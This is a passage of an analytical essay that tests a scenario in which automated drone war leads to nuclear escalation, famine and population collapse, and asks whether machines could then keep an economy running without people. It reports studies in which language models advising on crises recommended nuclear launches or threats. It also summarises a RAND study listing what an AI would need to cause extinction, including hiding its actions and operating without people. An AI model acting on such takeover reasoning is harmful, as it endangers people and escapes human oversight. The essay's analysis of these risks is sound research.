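The rules of the game explain some of this. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they could have noticed that escalation helped them win. Payne also included random accidents that replaced an action with a more extreme one. All-out nuclear war happened in three games. A model deliberately chose it in one, and accidents caused it in the other two. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a comment on LessWrong, counts 46 accidents across the 21 games and objects that Payne included them in the totals without saying so. The objection seems fair, and including the accidents makes the rates a less reliable measure of what the models chose to do.

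Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for a single decision, 30 times in each condition. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, so launching them guaranteed victory without risk of retaliation, and the prompt didn't mention victims. When the country was already winning, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in every English run and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones, which shows that the language of a question can change the advice. Because the game excluded retaliation, it can't show whether deterrence works.

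The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found the least escalation. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models to questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models couldn't ask for more information or consult allies, and no human experts answered the same questions for comparison.

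GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs under every condition, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, and chose nuclear use in under 2% of Jensen and colleagues' crisis questions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, which gave the model repeated chances to use nuclear weapons, but even a 2% chance per turn would add up to only about 28% over a game. The design of the test apparently matters more than the model, so none of these figures is a good estimate of what a model would do in a real crisis.

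Researchers also disagree about what the games are good for. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers and argue that nobody knows yet where the escalation comes from. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) warns that a language model may determine both what a country attempts and what happens as a result, as in Rivera and colleagues' games, where a second model described the consequences of each turn. Matlin thinks such games should be used to find faults in AI advisers and shouldn't guide military planning without an auditable safety case.

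The experiments support a modest worry about leaders taking advice from language models. A leader in a hurry could run a model once and be advised to make a nuclear threat, without knowing that another run might have recommended restraint. The experiments are much weaker evidence about drone fleets, whose controllers are not language models.

### Why wars are hard to end

War harms both sides, so there is usually a settlement that both would prefer to more fighting. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that the two sides may still fail to reach it because neither can trust the other to keep to it.

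Suppose A and B are fighting over land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting on would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, so both should accept an even split. Now suppose A's factories will raise its chance of winning to 80% by next year. A could then expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a new war, so it would demand at least that much, leaving B with 30 at most. If B cares about the years beyond next year, it does better to fight now than to accept 50 and lose much of it later.

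Automation could make such problems more common. Training an army takes years, but a factory can replace a fleet of cheap drones in months, and new software could improve all of them overnight. Each side would have reason to fear that the other was using a ceasefire to gain a military advantage, and inspectors would struggle to reassure either side, because software is easy to hide and change.

Fighting can continue after leaders agree on peace if their forces don't get the news. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans on 8 January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty, because the news hadn't yet crossed the Atlantic. Radio largely solved this problem, but jamming could bring it back. Armies want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, and an order to stop may not reach a drone operating without one.

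Someone with the authority to order the forces to stop must also still be alive. Japan's surrender in 1945 depended heavily on the emperor's authority, and some officers still tried to prevent the broadcast of his announcement. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant in the Philippines, dismissed leaflets and messages as tricks and held out until 1974, when his former commander flew in and relieved him of duty in person. A drone that accepted only orders signed with a secret digital key would be even harder to stop. If an attack had killed everyone who held the key, the survivors might be willing to surrender but unable to stop their own weapons.

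Replacing soldiers with drones that follow orders removes one way a war can end, which is for the soldiers to refuse to fight. In October 1918, German sailors mutinied when their commanders planned a last battle against the British fleet, and the revolt spread and helped bring down the government.

Most drones, however, can't fight for long without people. A small attack drone's battery usually runs out in less than an hour, and crews have to charge, arm and launch the next one. If the crews died, the drones would soon stop flying unless machines had taken over the crews' work. Weapons that can lie in wait could remain a threat for longer.

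### Weapons that outlast their war

Landmines are the clearest precedent for weapons that go on killing after a war. Cambodia's civil war ended in the late 1990s, and mines and other leftover explosives still kill and injure people there. A mine needs no fuel or commander, and a peace agreement doesn't disarm it. An armed ground robot could pose a similar danger if it stayed switched off most of the time and turned on when a sensor detected movement. It could also move, so a map of where soldiers had left it would be little help to the people clearing it.

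One remedy is an expiry timer, which disables a weapon after a set time unless its owner renews it. A 1907 treaty already required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, a 1996 protocol requires at least 90% to destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup to ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. If an army applied the same standard to a million waiting drones, up to 100,000 could still be active after a month, and up to 1,000 after four months.

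A recall code is a signal that orders weapons to stop. It can stop them sooner than a timer would, but if nobody is left to send the signal, or a weapon can't receive it, the weapon stays active. A timer eventually disables the weapon without any signal, so it is a much better safeguard in a war that might kill the commanders.

Armies have reasons to leave out both a recall code and a timer. An enemy that stole or forged the code could switch off the whole fleet, and one that knew about the timer could jam the signals that renew it and wait for the machines to shut down. The United States fits its long-range nuclear missiles with a remote self-destruct for test flights but not for real use, partly out of concern that an enemy might exploit it. A government that uses its fleet as a threat has a further reason to leave out the timer, because the threat is weaker if a rival can hope to survive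 until the timer runs out.

An army sometimes benefits from weapons that expire, since it may want to advance through an area where it has left them. But a frightened state may decide that the restriction is too dangerous to accept. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently withdrawn from the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, because they fear a Russian attack. Timers are most likely to become standard if states agree on them in peacetime, when leaving them out brings little immediate advantage.

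### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt Critch and Tsimerman's story about states, which doesn't mention them. A reader replying to *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, an online post about automated states that stop supporting their populations, points out that drones are better than guns in a battle but no better than nuclear weapons as strategic weapons. A country with a much weaker drone fleet could still destroy an invader's cities with nuclear weapons, which gives the invader a strong reason to stop well short of total war.

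History supports the objection. Nuclear powers have fought each other directly only on a small scale, as the Soviet Union and China did in 1969 and India and Pakistan did in 1999. Russia and NATO have avoided direct fighting throughout the war in Ukraine, despite the many drones used there and the weapons NATO countries have supplied. But this record covers only about 80 years and may be partly luck.

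Drones would have to be extremely effective to remove a rival's ability to retaliate. If the rival has 20 nuclear launchers and an attack has a 90% chance of destroying each one independently, the chance of destroying them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Even at 99% per launcher, the chance is only about 82%, leaving a nearly one-in-five chance that at least one survives. Missile submarines at sea are also very hard to find. The attacker's odds would be better if a single failure, such as a hacked communications network, could disable many launchers at once.

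Automation could weaken deterrence without making a perfect first strike possible. A government that fears such a strike may put its forces on higher alert or allow them to launch sooner. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine damaged some bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 its drones hit a Russian radar station used to detect incoming missiles. Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons, but in both cases people had time to consider what Ukraine was trying to do. A fleet programmed to respond when a red line is crossed might not allow that time.

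Automated retaliation has a similar drawback. Payne mentions experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control over whether to carry them out. This could strengthen deterrence against a deliberate attack, but it would make a false alarm far more dangerous. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are useful, but they don't cover the conventional drones that might start the escalation or the AI advice that leaders might receive during it.

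Deterrence therefore makes a total war fought mainly with drones unlikely between nuclear powers. It does less to prevent a limited war, because each side may expect the other's fear of nuclear weapons to keep the fighting small. If automated attacks then spread to radars, bombers or command posts, a government might use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. In that version of the scenario, drone attacks would start the escalation, but nuclear weapons and the resulting famine would cause most of the deaths.

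## From total war to population collapse

In the scenario's fifth step, the war kills a large share of humanity within years. Drones are very unlikely to kill that many people by themselves, even at several times current output, so most of the deaths would have to come from hunger and disease.

People disagree about how many deaths would count as a collapse. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 research review by ÓhÉigeartaigh, cites the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of 10% of the world's population. That is now about 830 million people, roughly ten times as many as died in the Second World War.

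### One drone, one death

Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018) gives an early estimate of what it would take for drones to kill everyone. The title refers to a 2017 short film in which terrorists attack students with tiny drones.

Turchin calculated that enough drones to kill everyone would cost $300 billion. He assumed a population of around 10 billion, although it was then about 7.6 billion, and at most one death per drone. He priced each drone at $30, which was then the price of a small one with a camera. He treated the total as a minimum because it leaves out defences and the cost of getting the drones to their victims. At $500 each, roughly the price of a Ukrainian attack drone, the total would be $5 trillion, nearly twice what the world's governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

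In Turchin's view, autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

- General AI arrives late compared with narrow AI and manufacturing. Otherwise something more powerful than drones would exist before anyone had built enough of them. General AI has advanced quickly since 2018, so this condition looks less likely to hold.
- Drones become extremely cheap, at under $1 each. Elsewhere in the paper the limit is $10. Attack drones still cost far more than either.
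- Defences fall behind. They have done so in part, since drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, but both sides also stop many of them.
- Countries come to regard drone swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. Russia already sends long-range drones against Ukrainian cities, but armies mostly buy small drones to use against soldiers and vehicles.

Turchin concluded that drones alone were unlikely to cause extinction and put the chance at about 1%, though his paper gives no derivation for that figure. He thought drones were much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons. He also thought armies might be able to build tens of billions of small drones in the 2020s. Ukraine, one of the largest producers, built nearly 2 million in 2024.

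If the world's armies used ten million drones a year and a fifth of them each killed one person, drones would kill 2 million people a year, or about 0.02% of humanity. A fifth is probably an overestimate, because many drones miss, get jammed or hit equipment. The world's population would still grow, since it currently grows by around 70 million a year. Killing 10% of humanity at 2 million people a year would take about 415 years.

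To cause a population collapse in one year, armies would need about 4 billion drones. If output doubled every year, it would reach that level in just under nine years, so the number isn't physically absurd. But factories would have to keep doubling their output while being targeted, and people would have to stay as easy to hit as before.

### Hunger and disease in ordinary wars

Wars also kill people by closing hospitals, driving families from their homes and ruining harvests. *Global Burden of Armed Violence*, a 2008 report by the Geneva Declaration, found that in most recent conflicts with good data, between three and fifteen people died indirectly for each person killed by violence. The International Rescue Committee estimated 5.4 million excess deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo between 1998 and 2007, nearly all from disease and malnutrition. Critics thought the total was much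 too high because the committee had assumed that few people would have died in peacetime.

If drones killed 2 million people a year and each of those deaths led to fifteen indirect ones, the war would kill 32 million people a year, or about 0.4% of humanity. At that rate, it would take 26 years to kill 10%. A drone war could therefore cause a collapse only by breaking something that people far from the fighting also depend on, not just by being larger than an ordinary war.

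Disease can spread far from the fighting. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, and the upper figure is more than either world war killed. The First World War helped it spread by crowding soldiers into camps and ships. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, but they had no immunity to a series of new diseases, and many also faced conquest and enslavement. Humanity as a whole is unlikely to be so vulnerable to a natural disease.

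An epidemic's death toll also depends on whether help arrives. During the war in Yemen, doctors recorded more than 2 million suspected cases of cholera but only about 4,000 deaths, largely because treatment is cheap and aid organisations could deliver it. In a war that disrupted every donor country, the same outbreak might kill many times more people.

### Losing power, fertiliser and trade

Modern farms depend on industry for fertiliser, pesticides, fuel and electric pumps. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated what would happen to harvests if a worldwide loss of electricity shut down industry. Using maps that divide farmland into cells about 9 kilometres across, they modelled statistically how each cell's yields relate to its use of these inputs, allowing for climate and soil. They then calculated the yields of wheat, maize,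 rice and soybeans without industrial supplies.

In the model, yields fell by 15 to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, while farmers could still ration their stocks of industrial inputs. Once the stocks had run out, yields fell by 35 to 48%. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia lost up to 75%, while most African countries, where farmers use fewer of these inputs, lost less. The true losses would probably be larger, because the model leaves out improved seeds for lack of data.

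A 40% fall in yields need not starve 40% of people, because much of the world's grain doesn't feed people directly. Of every 100 tonnes grown, people eat roughly 45, animals eat about 35, and the rest goes to fuel, seed and other uses. A harvest of 60 tonnes would still give people their 45 if they slaughtered most of the animals and stopped making fuel from grain. After a 75% fall, only 25 tonnes would be left, little more than half of what people eat now.

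The yield estimates also leave out the difficulty of harvesting, milling and moving grain without much fuel or power. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a breakdown of power and food supply would quickly make cities uninhabitable. Such a breakdown may be the most plausible way for a war without nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, because large cities hold limited stocks of food and their inhabitants can't all move to the countryside and farm.

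But a drone war would probably not cut off power everywhere. Moersdorf and colleagues considered causes that could affect most of the world at about the same time, such as solar storms, coordinated cyberattacks or a pandemic that kept people from work. Drones would damage the power supply mainly in the countries at war. Russia has repeatedly attacked Ukraine's grid since 2022, and engineers have kept restoring it with equipment from abroad, which suggests that even one country's power is difficult to cut off for long. Countries outside the war could go on farming, and their exports could save many lives if they kept trading.

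In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled countries as a network linked by the amount of food they trade, and reduced each country's exports in proportion to its loss of yield. After a worldwide loss of industry, most countries lost 25 to 50% of their food imports. After a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that cooled the climate, most lost 50 to 100%, because the cold reduced yields especially sharply in the main exporting countries.

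The rule that exports fall in proportion to yields is probably too optimistic. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and sells 30. If its harvest falls by 30%, the rule implies that it still sells 21 tonnes. A government that fed its own people first would sell nothing. Governments have limited exports during much smaller shortages. When rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and others restricted exports, and prices rose further.

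### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could make food scarce everywhere, even in countries that stayed out of the war. Soot from burning cities could rise so high into the atmosphere that rain couldn't wash it out, and it would dim the sunlight and cool the Earth for about a decade. Xia and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate of the resulting famine, which ÓhÉigeartaigh summarises as more than 2 billion deaths after a war between India and Pakistan and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States.

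The larger war involves 4,400 nuclear weapons and 150 million tonnes of soot. The explosions kill 360 million people. Three to four years later, the world's farmers are growing about 90% fewer calories than before. By the end of the second year, about 5.3 billion people have no food, or about 80% of the 6.7 billion alive in 2010, the year of the population data. They starve, and hunger kills about fifteen times as many people as the explosions.

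The calculation assumes that each country divides its food so that as many people as possible receive 1,911 calories a day, enough to survive, and that everyone else starves. A country with enough food for an average of 1,500 calories per person per day would keep 78% of its people alive. Real governments would not ration so ruthlessly or efficiently, so more people would die. The estimate also assumes that international food trade stops completely and that people keep feeding half of the usual grain to animals. Some trade might continue, and people might feed less grain to animals, so the death toll could also be lower.

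In the same model, a third as much soot, 47 million tonnes, leaves 2.5 billion people without food. But if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone. Later work by Rivers and colleagues, which assumes continued trade and a rapid switch to other foods such as seaweed, also concludes that cooperation could prevent many, possibly all, of the deaths from famine. Countries seem unlikely to cooperate so well just after a world war.

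The amount of soot is also disputed. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites modelling by Reisner and colleagues that found less soot would form and spread. The disagreement is partly about how well modern cities burn, and views on nuclear winter have ranged from impossible to practically certain. One calculation, based on 22 million tonnes of soot, estimates 392 million famine deaths after a large nuclear war, or about 4.4% of humanity. The published estimates differ by a factor of more than ten, depending on assumptions that nobody can test.

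None of these estimates of famine from soot combines the cold with the loss of industry, though the countries hit by nuclear weapons would suffer both. If cold halved the harvest and a lack of fertiliser and fuel cut the rest by 40%, farmers would harvest 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the usual amount. This probably exaggerates the effect, because crops stunted by cold would have made less use of the fertiliser anyway.

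A total war that stayed conventional would probably kill a few per cent of humanity at most, unless it shut down industry across much of the world. A large nuclear war could plausibly kill more than half. The fifth step therefore depends mainly on whether the war becomes nuclear, and drones matter mostly for how they affect that risk.

### How populations recovered

Losses on the scale of a collapse have happened before, but only within particular regions. The figures here are approximate, and historians dispute most of the older ones.

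| Catastrophe | Share of the population lost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War, whole world | 3% over six years | World population was higher in 1950 than in 1940 |
| Second World War, Soviet Union | 14% | About ten years after the war |
| Thirty Years' War, German lands | 15–35% over thirty years | Several generations |
| Black Death, Europe | A third to a half within a few years | 150 years or more |
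| Epidemics and conquest, the Americas | 90% over about a century | Around 1850, largely through immigration |

No war has killed a tenth of humanity within a few years, except possibly some medieval wars whose records are too poor to tell. The wars that killed the largest shares of the population, such as the Thirty Years' War, did so mostly through hunger and disease, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

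How long recovery takes depends on the share s of people who survive and on the yearly growth rate r:

t = ln(1/s)/r

If half of humanity survived and the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to its old size in about 69 years. If only a fifth survived, it would take about 160 years at 1% and 80 at 2%.

Populations don't always recover. The famine of the 1840s killed about a million people in Ireland, and at least another million emigrated within a few years. Emigration continued for generations, and the island still has fewer inhabitants than in 1841. Most regions that recovered could trade with places that had escaped the disaster. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have much less help from outside, though they would have tools, buildings and books that medieval farmers lacked.

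### Losing soldiers faster than children are born

*Varieties of Doom*, an essay that a reader wrote and cited in a reply to *Doom argument without ASI or misalignment*, describes a slower and milder route. In this scenario, long wars with very lethal autonomous weapons kill many young people in countries that already have few children, while machines become cheaper than people as both workers and soldiers. At some point a government gains more security by paying for another machine than by supporting another family. It then has no reason to treat a shrinking population as an emergency, and the decline continues.

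The essay compares this to the decline of American horses. More than 1.3 million horses and mules from the United States went to the First World War, which made the remaining ones more expensive and helped cars to compete. The number of horses fell from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023, which the essay notes is still a quarter of the peak and far from extinction.

This argument depends mostly on birth rates. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and the essay puts the rate at 1.41 in Russia and 0.98 in Ukraine. If those rates lasted and nobody migrated, the generation born three generations from now would be about 30% as large as today's in Russia and about 10% as large in Ukraine. That decline would take most of a century, which is too slow to count as a population collapse.

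War deaths have little effect on the size of the world's population. Even 2 million a year would equal about 1.5% of the roughly 130 million annual births. The losses matter much more to a small country, especially when refugees don't return. Replacing soldiers with machines also makes population collapse from war deaths less likely, because an army then has fewer soldiers to lose.

One weakness in the comparison with horses is that owners decided how many to breed, and stopped because they no longer needed them, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. Many want children even though they cost money. The essay replies that birth rates have fallen almost everywhere as children became an expense instead of a source of labour, and that governments have had little success in raising them. This is a fair reason to expect populations to shrink, but not much evidence that war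 or AI would be the cause.

### States that stop supporting their people

The post to which that reader was replying makes a harsher argument, in which governments divert resources from people to weapons. It requires no superintelligence and no misaligned AI, and nobody in it wants to kill anyone for its own sake. The post starts from seven premises:

1. A country's power comes from military strength and international trade.
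2. Both require labour and resources.
3. A state that kills its own people has less labour.
4. Most of the economy now exists to provide people with things such as food, housing and entertainment.
5. AI will do most human work.
6. States can redirect the resources that support people to arms, industry and exports.
7. States compete for power, and one with many times the strength of its rivals can dominate or overrun them.

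Until now, governments that wanted power have needed healthy workers and soldiers, so they had a reason to keep people fed. Once machines do the work, the argument goes, people use resources without adding to the state's power. A state that stops supporting them becomes many times stronger, and its rivals must do the same or be overrun. Other states could try to stop the first one that does this, but they would have to attack a nuclear power on the basis of a forecast. So every state abandons its population, and most of humanity dies.

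The reader replied that states would be unlikely to do this, if only out of inertia, but agreed with a weaker claim, that states could come under pressure to divert whatever they might have spent on human welfare to autonomous weapons and supercomputers. The post's author answered that it would be a race, because as soon as most people had no jobs, getting rid of them would be profitable for the first time in history. The deaths might come from displacement and starvation, as food and water went to exports and other uses.

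One objection was that weaker countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The author answered that the first states to automate fully would be nuclear powers themselves. This doesn't really answer the objection, because nuclear weapons protect such a state from attack but don't allow it to overrun other nuclear powers, and without that threat those powers have much less reason to copy it. The reader concluded, more worryingly, that countries wanting to stay out of this competition would need their own nuclear weapons.

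The weakest part of the argument is its conclusion that the gain in strength would be many-fold. Suppose an automated economy produces 100 units a year, of which 60 go to people's consumption, 3 to arms and 37 to everything else. Moving all 60 to arms would raise military spending from 3 to 63, a 21-fold increase. But keeping people alive takes far less than they consume in a rich country. If it took 10 units, a state could move the other 50 to arms and spend 53. A state that let everyone die would spend 63, about 19% more, which probably wouldn't be enough to overrun the first. If automation made the economy ten times as large, keeping people alive would take only 1% of output, and the advantage would almost disappear.

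Competition of this kind gives states a strong reason to make their people poor and a much weaker one to let them die. Governments that put power first have sometimes let them die anyway. The Soviet Union exported well over a million tonnes of grain a year in 1932 and 1933 to help pay for industrialisation, while millions of its people starved. China also exported grain during the famine that began in 1959. Both governments still needed workers, but that didn't protect everyone. Inertia looks like a poor safeguard under a dictatorship, and a better one where people can vote.

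This route also requires AI to have already taken over most work, including farming, mining and weapons manufacturing. The rest of the drone scenario can lead to total war much earlier, when most governments would still need their people.

### Collapse and extinction

The commenter who wrote the drone scenario left open whether the war would end in collapse or extinction. These outcomes are very different, because even if 99% of humanity died, more than 80 million people would be left, about as many as live in Germany.

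Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank that studied nuclear strategy during the Cold War, have tried to find out whether AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for counterexamples involving nuclear war, disease and climate change.

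They found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war, even if all of the more than 12,000 warheads were launched. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or make all farmland radioactive, and the fires would produce less soot than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. They could not rule out extinction by engineered disease, though isolated communities would be hard to reach. Deliberately heating the planet with gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could in principle leave nowhere habitable, but somebody would have to produce enormous quantities of them without being stopped.

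According to Vermeer's team, an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the intent to do so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The last matters because killing the scattered survivors would take further action after society had broken down. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that extinction would not be plausible in any of the three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

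Critics object that a highly capable AI system needn't confine itself to three methods people already know about. They also argue that it could take control after killing relatively few people, as conquerors usually do, and then take as long as it liked to kill the rest. These objections carry some weight against the study as a judgement on superintelligence, but less here, because the drone scenario has no superintelligence and nobody in it is trying to kill everyone. Its generals want to defeat an enemy, and most of the deaths come from hunger they may not have intended. RAND's reasoning therefore suggests collapse rather than extinction.

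ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches a similar view from the wider literature. A nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, and killing everyone would be difficult even for several catastrophes combined. But a society recovering from one disaster is less able to deal with the next. According to the RAND study, as quoted in The Sociable, the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild, because they would be far more vulnerable.

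The number of survivors needed to eventually revive the species is uncertain but probably small. Scientific American puts the minimum at a few thousand. Conservation biologists have a rule of thumb that an isolated population needs about 50 breeding adults to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long run. Some groups have survived with fewer. In 1790, nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with 18 Tahitians. Most of the men soon died, but by 1856 the island had nearly 200 inhabitants.

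How the survivors are spread out matters as well as how many there are. Suppose 500 isolated groups survived a war and each had a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The real chance would be higher because a long nuclear winter would affect many groups at once. But some places are much safer than others. In the model by Xia and colleagues, Australia could still feed its population even after the largest war, mainly because its wheat would suffer less from the cold.

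Survivors might not rebuild an industrial society. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that they probably would, even after the loss of 99% of the population, because they would still have so much knowledge and equipment. He worries more about fuel. The first industrial countries began with coal near the surface, and people have already burned much of it, so a society starting again might find it harder to industrialize than those countries did in the eighteenth century.

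## Whether AI systems could keep an economy running without people

AI systems run on computer chips, which only an advanced industrial economy can make, so they couldn't fall back on hand tools and rebuild after a collapse as human survivors could. In the scenario's last step, the surviving machines have to keep such an economy going, or rely on what is left of it until they can restart it.

### The smallest economy that would do

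An economy without people could drop most of what people now produce, such as food, housing and films. It would still have to generate electricity, run computers and robots, and repair or replace whatever broke, including the machines that did the repairs. Making replacements would require mining, metalworking, chemical production and chipmaking.

The robots and computers themselves would need little power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 calculation by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that a robot uses about 1 kilowatt and a server with eight AI processors about 12 kilowatts. Its central estimate is that such a server does as much computing as 30 human brains, though the plausible range covers a factor of ten thousand. On these figures, a million robots working at once would use 1 gigawatt, and the 33,000 or so servers directing them another 0.4 gigawatts.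 One large nuclear reactor produces roughly that total, but smelters and chip factories would need more.

This economy wouldn't need customers. One reader of Binder's calculation asked who would be buying a car every other day if the economy grew that fast. Another replied by describing automated factories on an alien planet, whose growth wouldn't depend on whether the local animals wanted the products. This seems physically right, since a steel mill needs ore and power but not shoppers. But without shoppers there would be no market prices to show what was scarce, so an AI system would have to plan production.

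*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation can finance its own growth without savings from workers' pay, and treats this as a question of saving and investment rather than technology. An economy could meet that condition and still depend on technicians to keep its power stations running, so after a collapse it would stop if they stopped working.

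The machines' attempt could have three outcomes:

- **Coasting.** The machines use up the fuel, spare parts and working robots that people left behind.
- **Partial recovery.** They repair things and make simple parts, but still depend on a shrinking stock of parts they can't make.
- **Self-sustaining growth.** They make everything they consist of, faster than it wears out.

### From a failed motor back to the mine

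Suppose a drone's motor burns out. A robot could take a motor from another drone or rewind the copper coil, which people do by hand in repair shops all over the world. A new magnet would be harder to make. The strongest ones contain neodymium, which refineries separate from very similar metals by passing the mixture through a long series of tanks of acid and solvent. China makes about 90% of these magnets.

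If the failed part is the chip that controls the motor, the chain is longer.

| Going back from the chip | What the step requires | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting it | A soldering tool and the right software | Find the fault and load the software |
| Packaging and testing | Resin, fine wire and test machines | Set up and repair the machines |
| Printing the circuits | Hundreds of steps over two or three months in a very clean factory | Maintain the equipment and trace defects |
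| Building the factory's equipment | Lenses, lasers, pumps and vacuum chambers from many suppliers | Much of the assembly and adjustment |
| Purifying silicon and chemicals | Furnaces, acids and extremely pure gases | Run the plants and deal with leaks |
| Mining | Quartz, copper ore, coal and explosives | Blast rock and repair the vehicles |

Some of these steps already need few people when everything is working. In a modern chip factory, carriers on overhead rails move silicon wafers from machine to machine, and some mines use driverless trucks. People mostly handle problems that are hard to plan for, such as working out why a pump has started to vibrate.

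An older factory could make the motor's chip, but the processors that run large language models depend on a few companies. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) names ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest circuits; TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer; and a small group of Korean and American memory makers. One of ASML's most advanced machines has more than 100,000 parts.

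Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shut down two Ukrainian companies that had supplied roughly half of the world's purified neon, which is used in the lasers that print chips. Chipmakers coped by drawing on stocks, recycling gas and finding other suppliers. Surviving machines could try to use stocks and recycle gas, but they would probably have no other suppliers.

People disagree about how much of the economy the machines would have to keep running. *The economy is a graph, not a pipeline*, a post from January 2026, argues that automated mining and manufacturing could form a nearly self-contained core that grows by itself and buys only a few things, such as chips, from outside. A reader objected that almost every product is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so the core would have to be at least as big as a large country's economy. Supporters of the idea think the core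 could be much smaller than today's manufacturing, most of which serves consumers. But either version would be enormous compared with a few thousand surviving robots, and the smaller one would still need chips from outside.

### A factory that copies itself

The idea of industrial closure comes largely from a NASA study group that met in the summer of 1980 to design a lunar factory that could copy itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a version in which a 100-ton "seed" lands, lays its own foundations and then makes 100 tons of its own components a year.

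*1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) divides closure into matter, energy and information. A fully closed factory would make all its parts, power itself and control the whole process. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that 90 to 96% closure was attainable for particular products. The remaining "vitamin parts" would come from Earth and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

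A factory can have a very high percentage and still be unable to copy itself. The report measures how much soil the factory has to process to get enough of each element:

R = O/(E × I)

O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts. Suppose a machine is 1% copper, the soil is 0.001% copper, and the factory extracts 93% of that copper. Then R = 0.01/(0.93 × 0.00001), or about 1,075 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine. If the factory processes only 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, it might have enough of everything else and reach 99% closure, but it would have less than a hundredth of the copper it needs for motors.

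The NASA group's figures follow this pattern. Processing 2 to 14 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of product was enough for 90% closure. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for a simplified factory built from 18 elements, and 2,984 for one with the 84 elements that American industry used. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), which also deals with industry in space, argues that extra steel can't replace missing motors or electronics, and that robots will be able to install solar arrays and imported reactors well before they can make the working parts.

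Making each missing part also requires new machines, which have parts of their own. Suppose a factory starts with a list of 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average 0.9 kinds that aren't yet on the list. The list grows by 900 kinds, then 810, and so on, toward a total of 1,000/(1 − 0.9) = 10,000. If the average is 0.99, the total is 100,000, and if it is 1, the list never stops growing. The list must end, since human industry makes all its own machines. The NASA group wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown, and nobody seems to have established it since.

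*Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) proposes getting around the chip problem with machines controlled by gears, levers and cams, which are much easier to make than semiconductors. The original probe would bring a supply of the parts these machines couldn't make themselves, and they could make all their other parts until that supply ran out. Such machines might be good enough for digging and hauling, but running a language model would still require chips.

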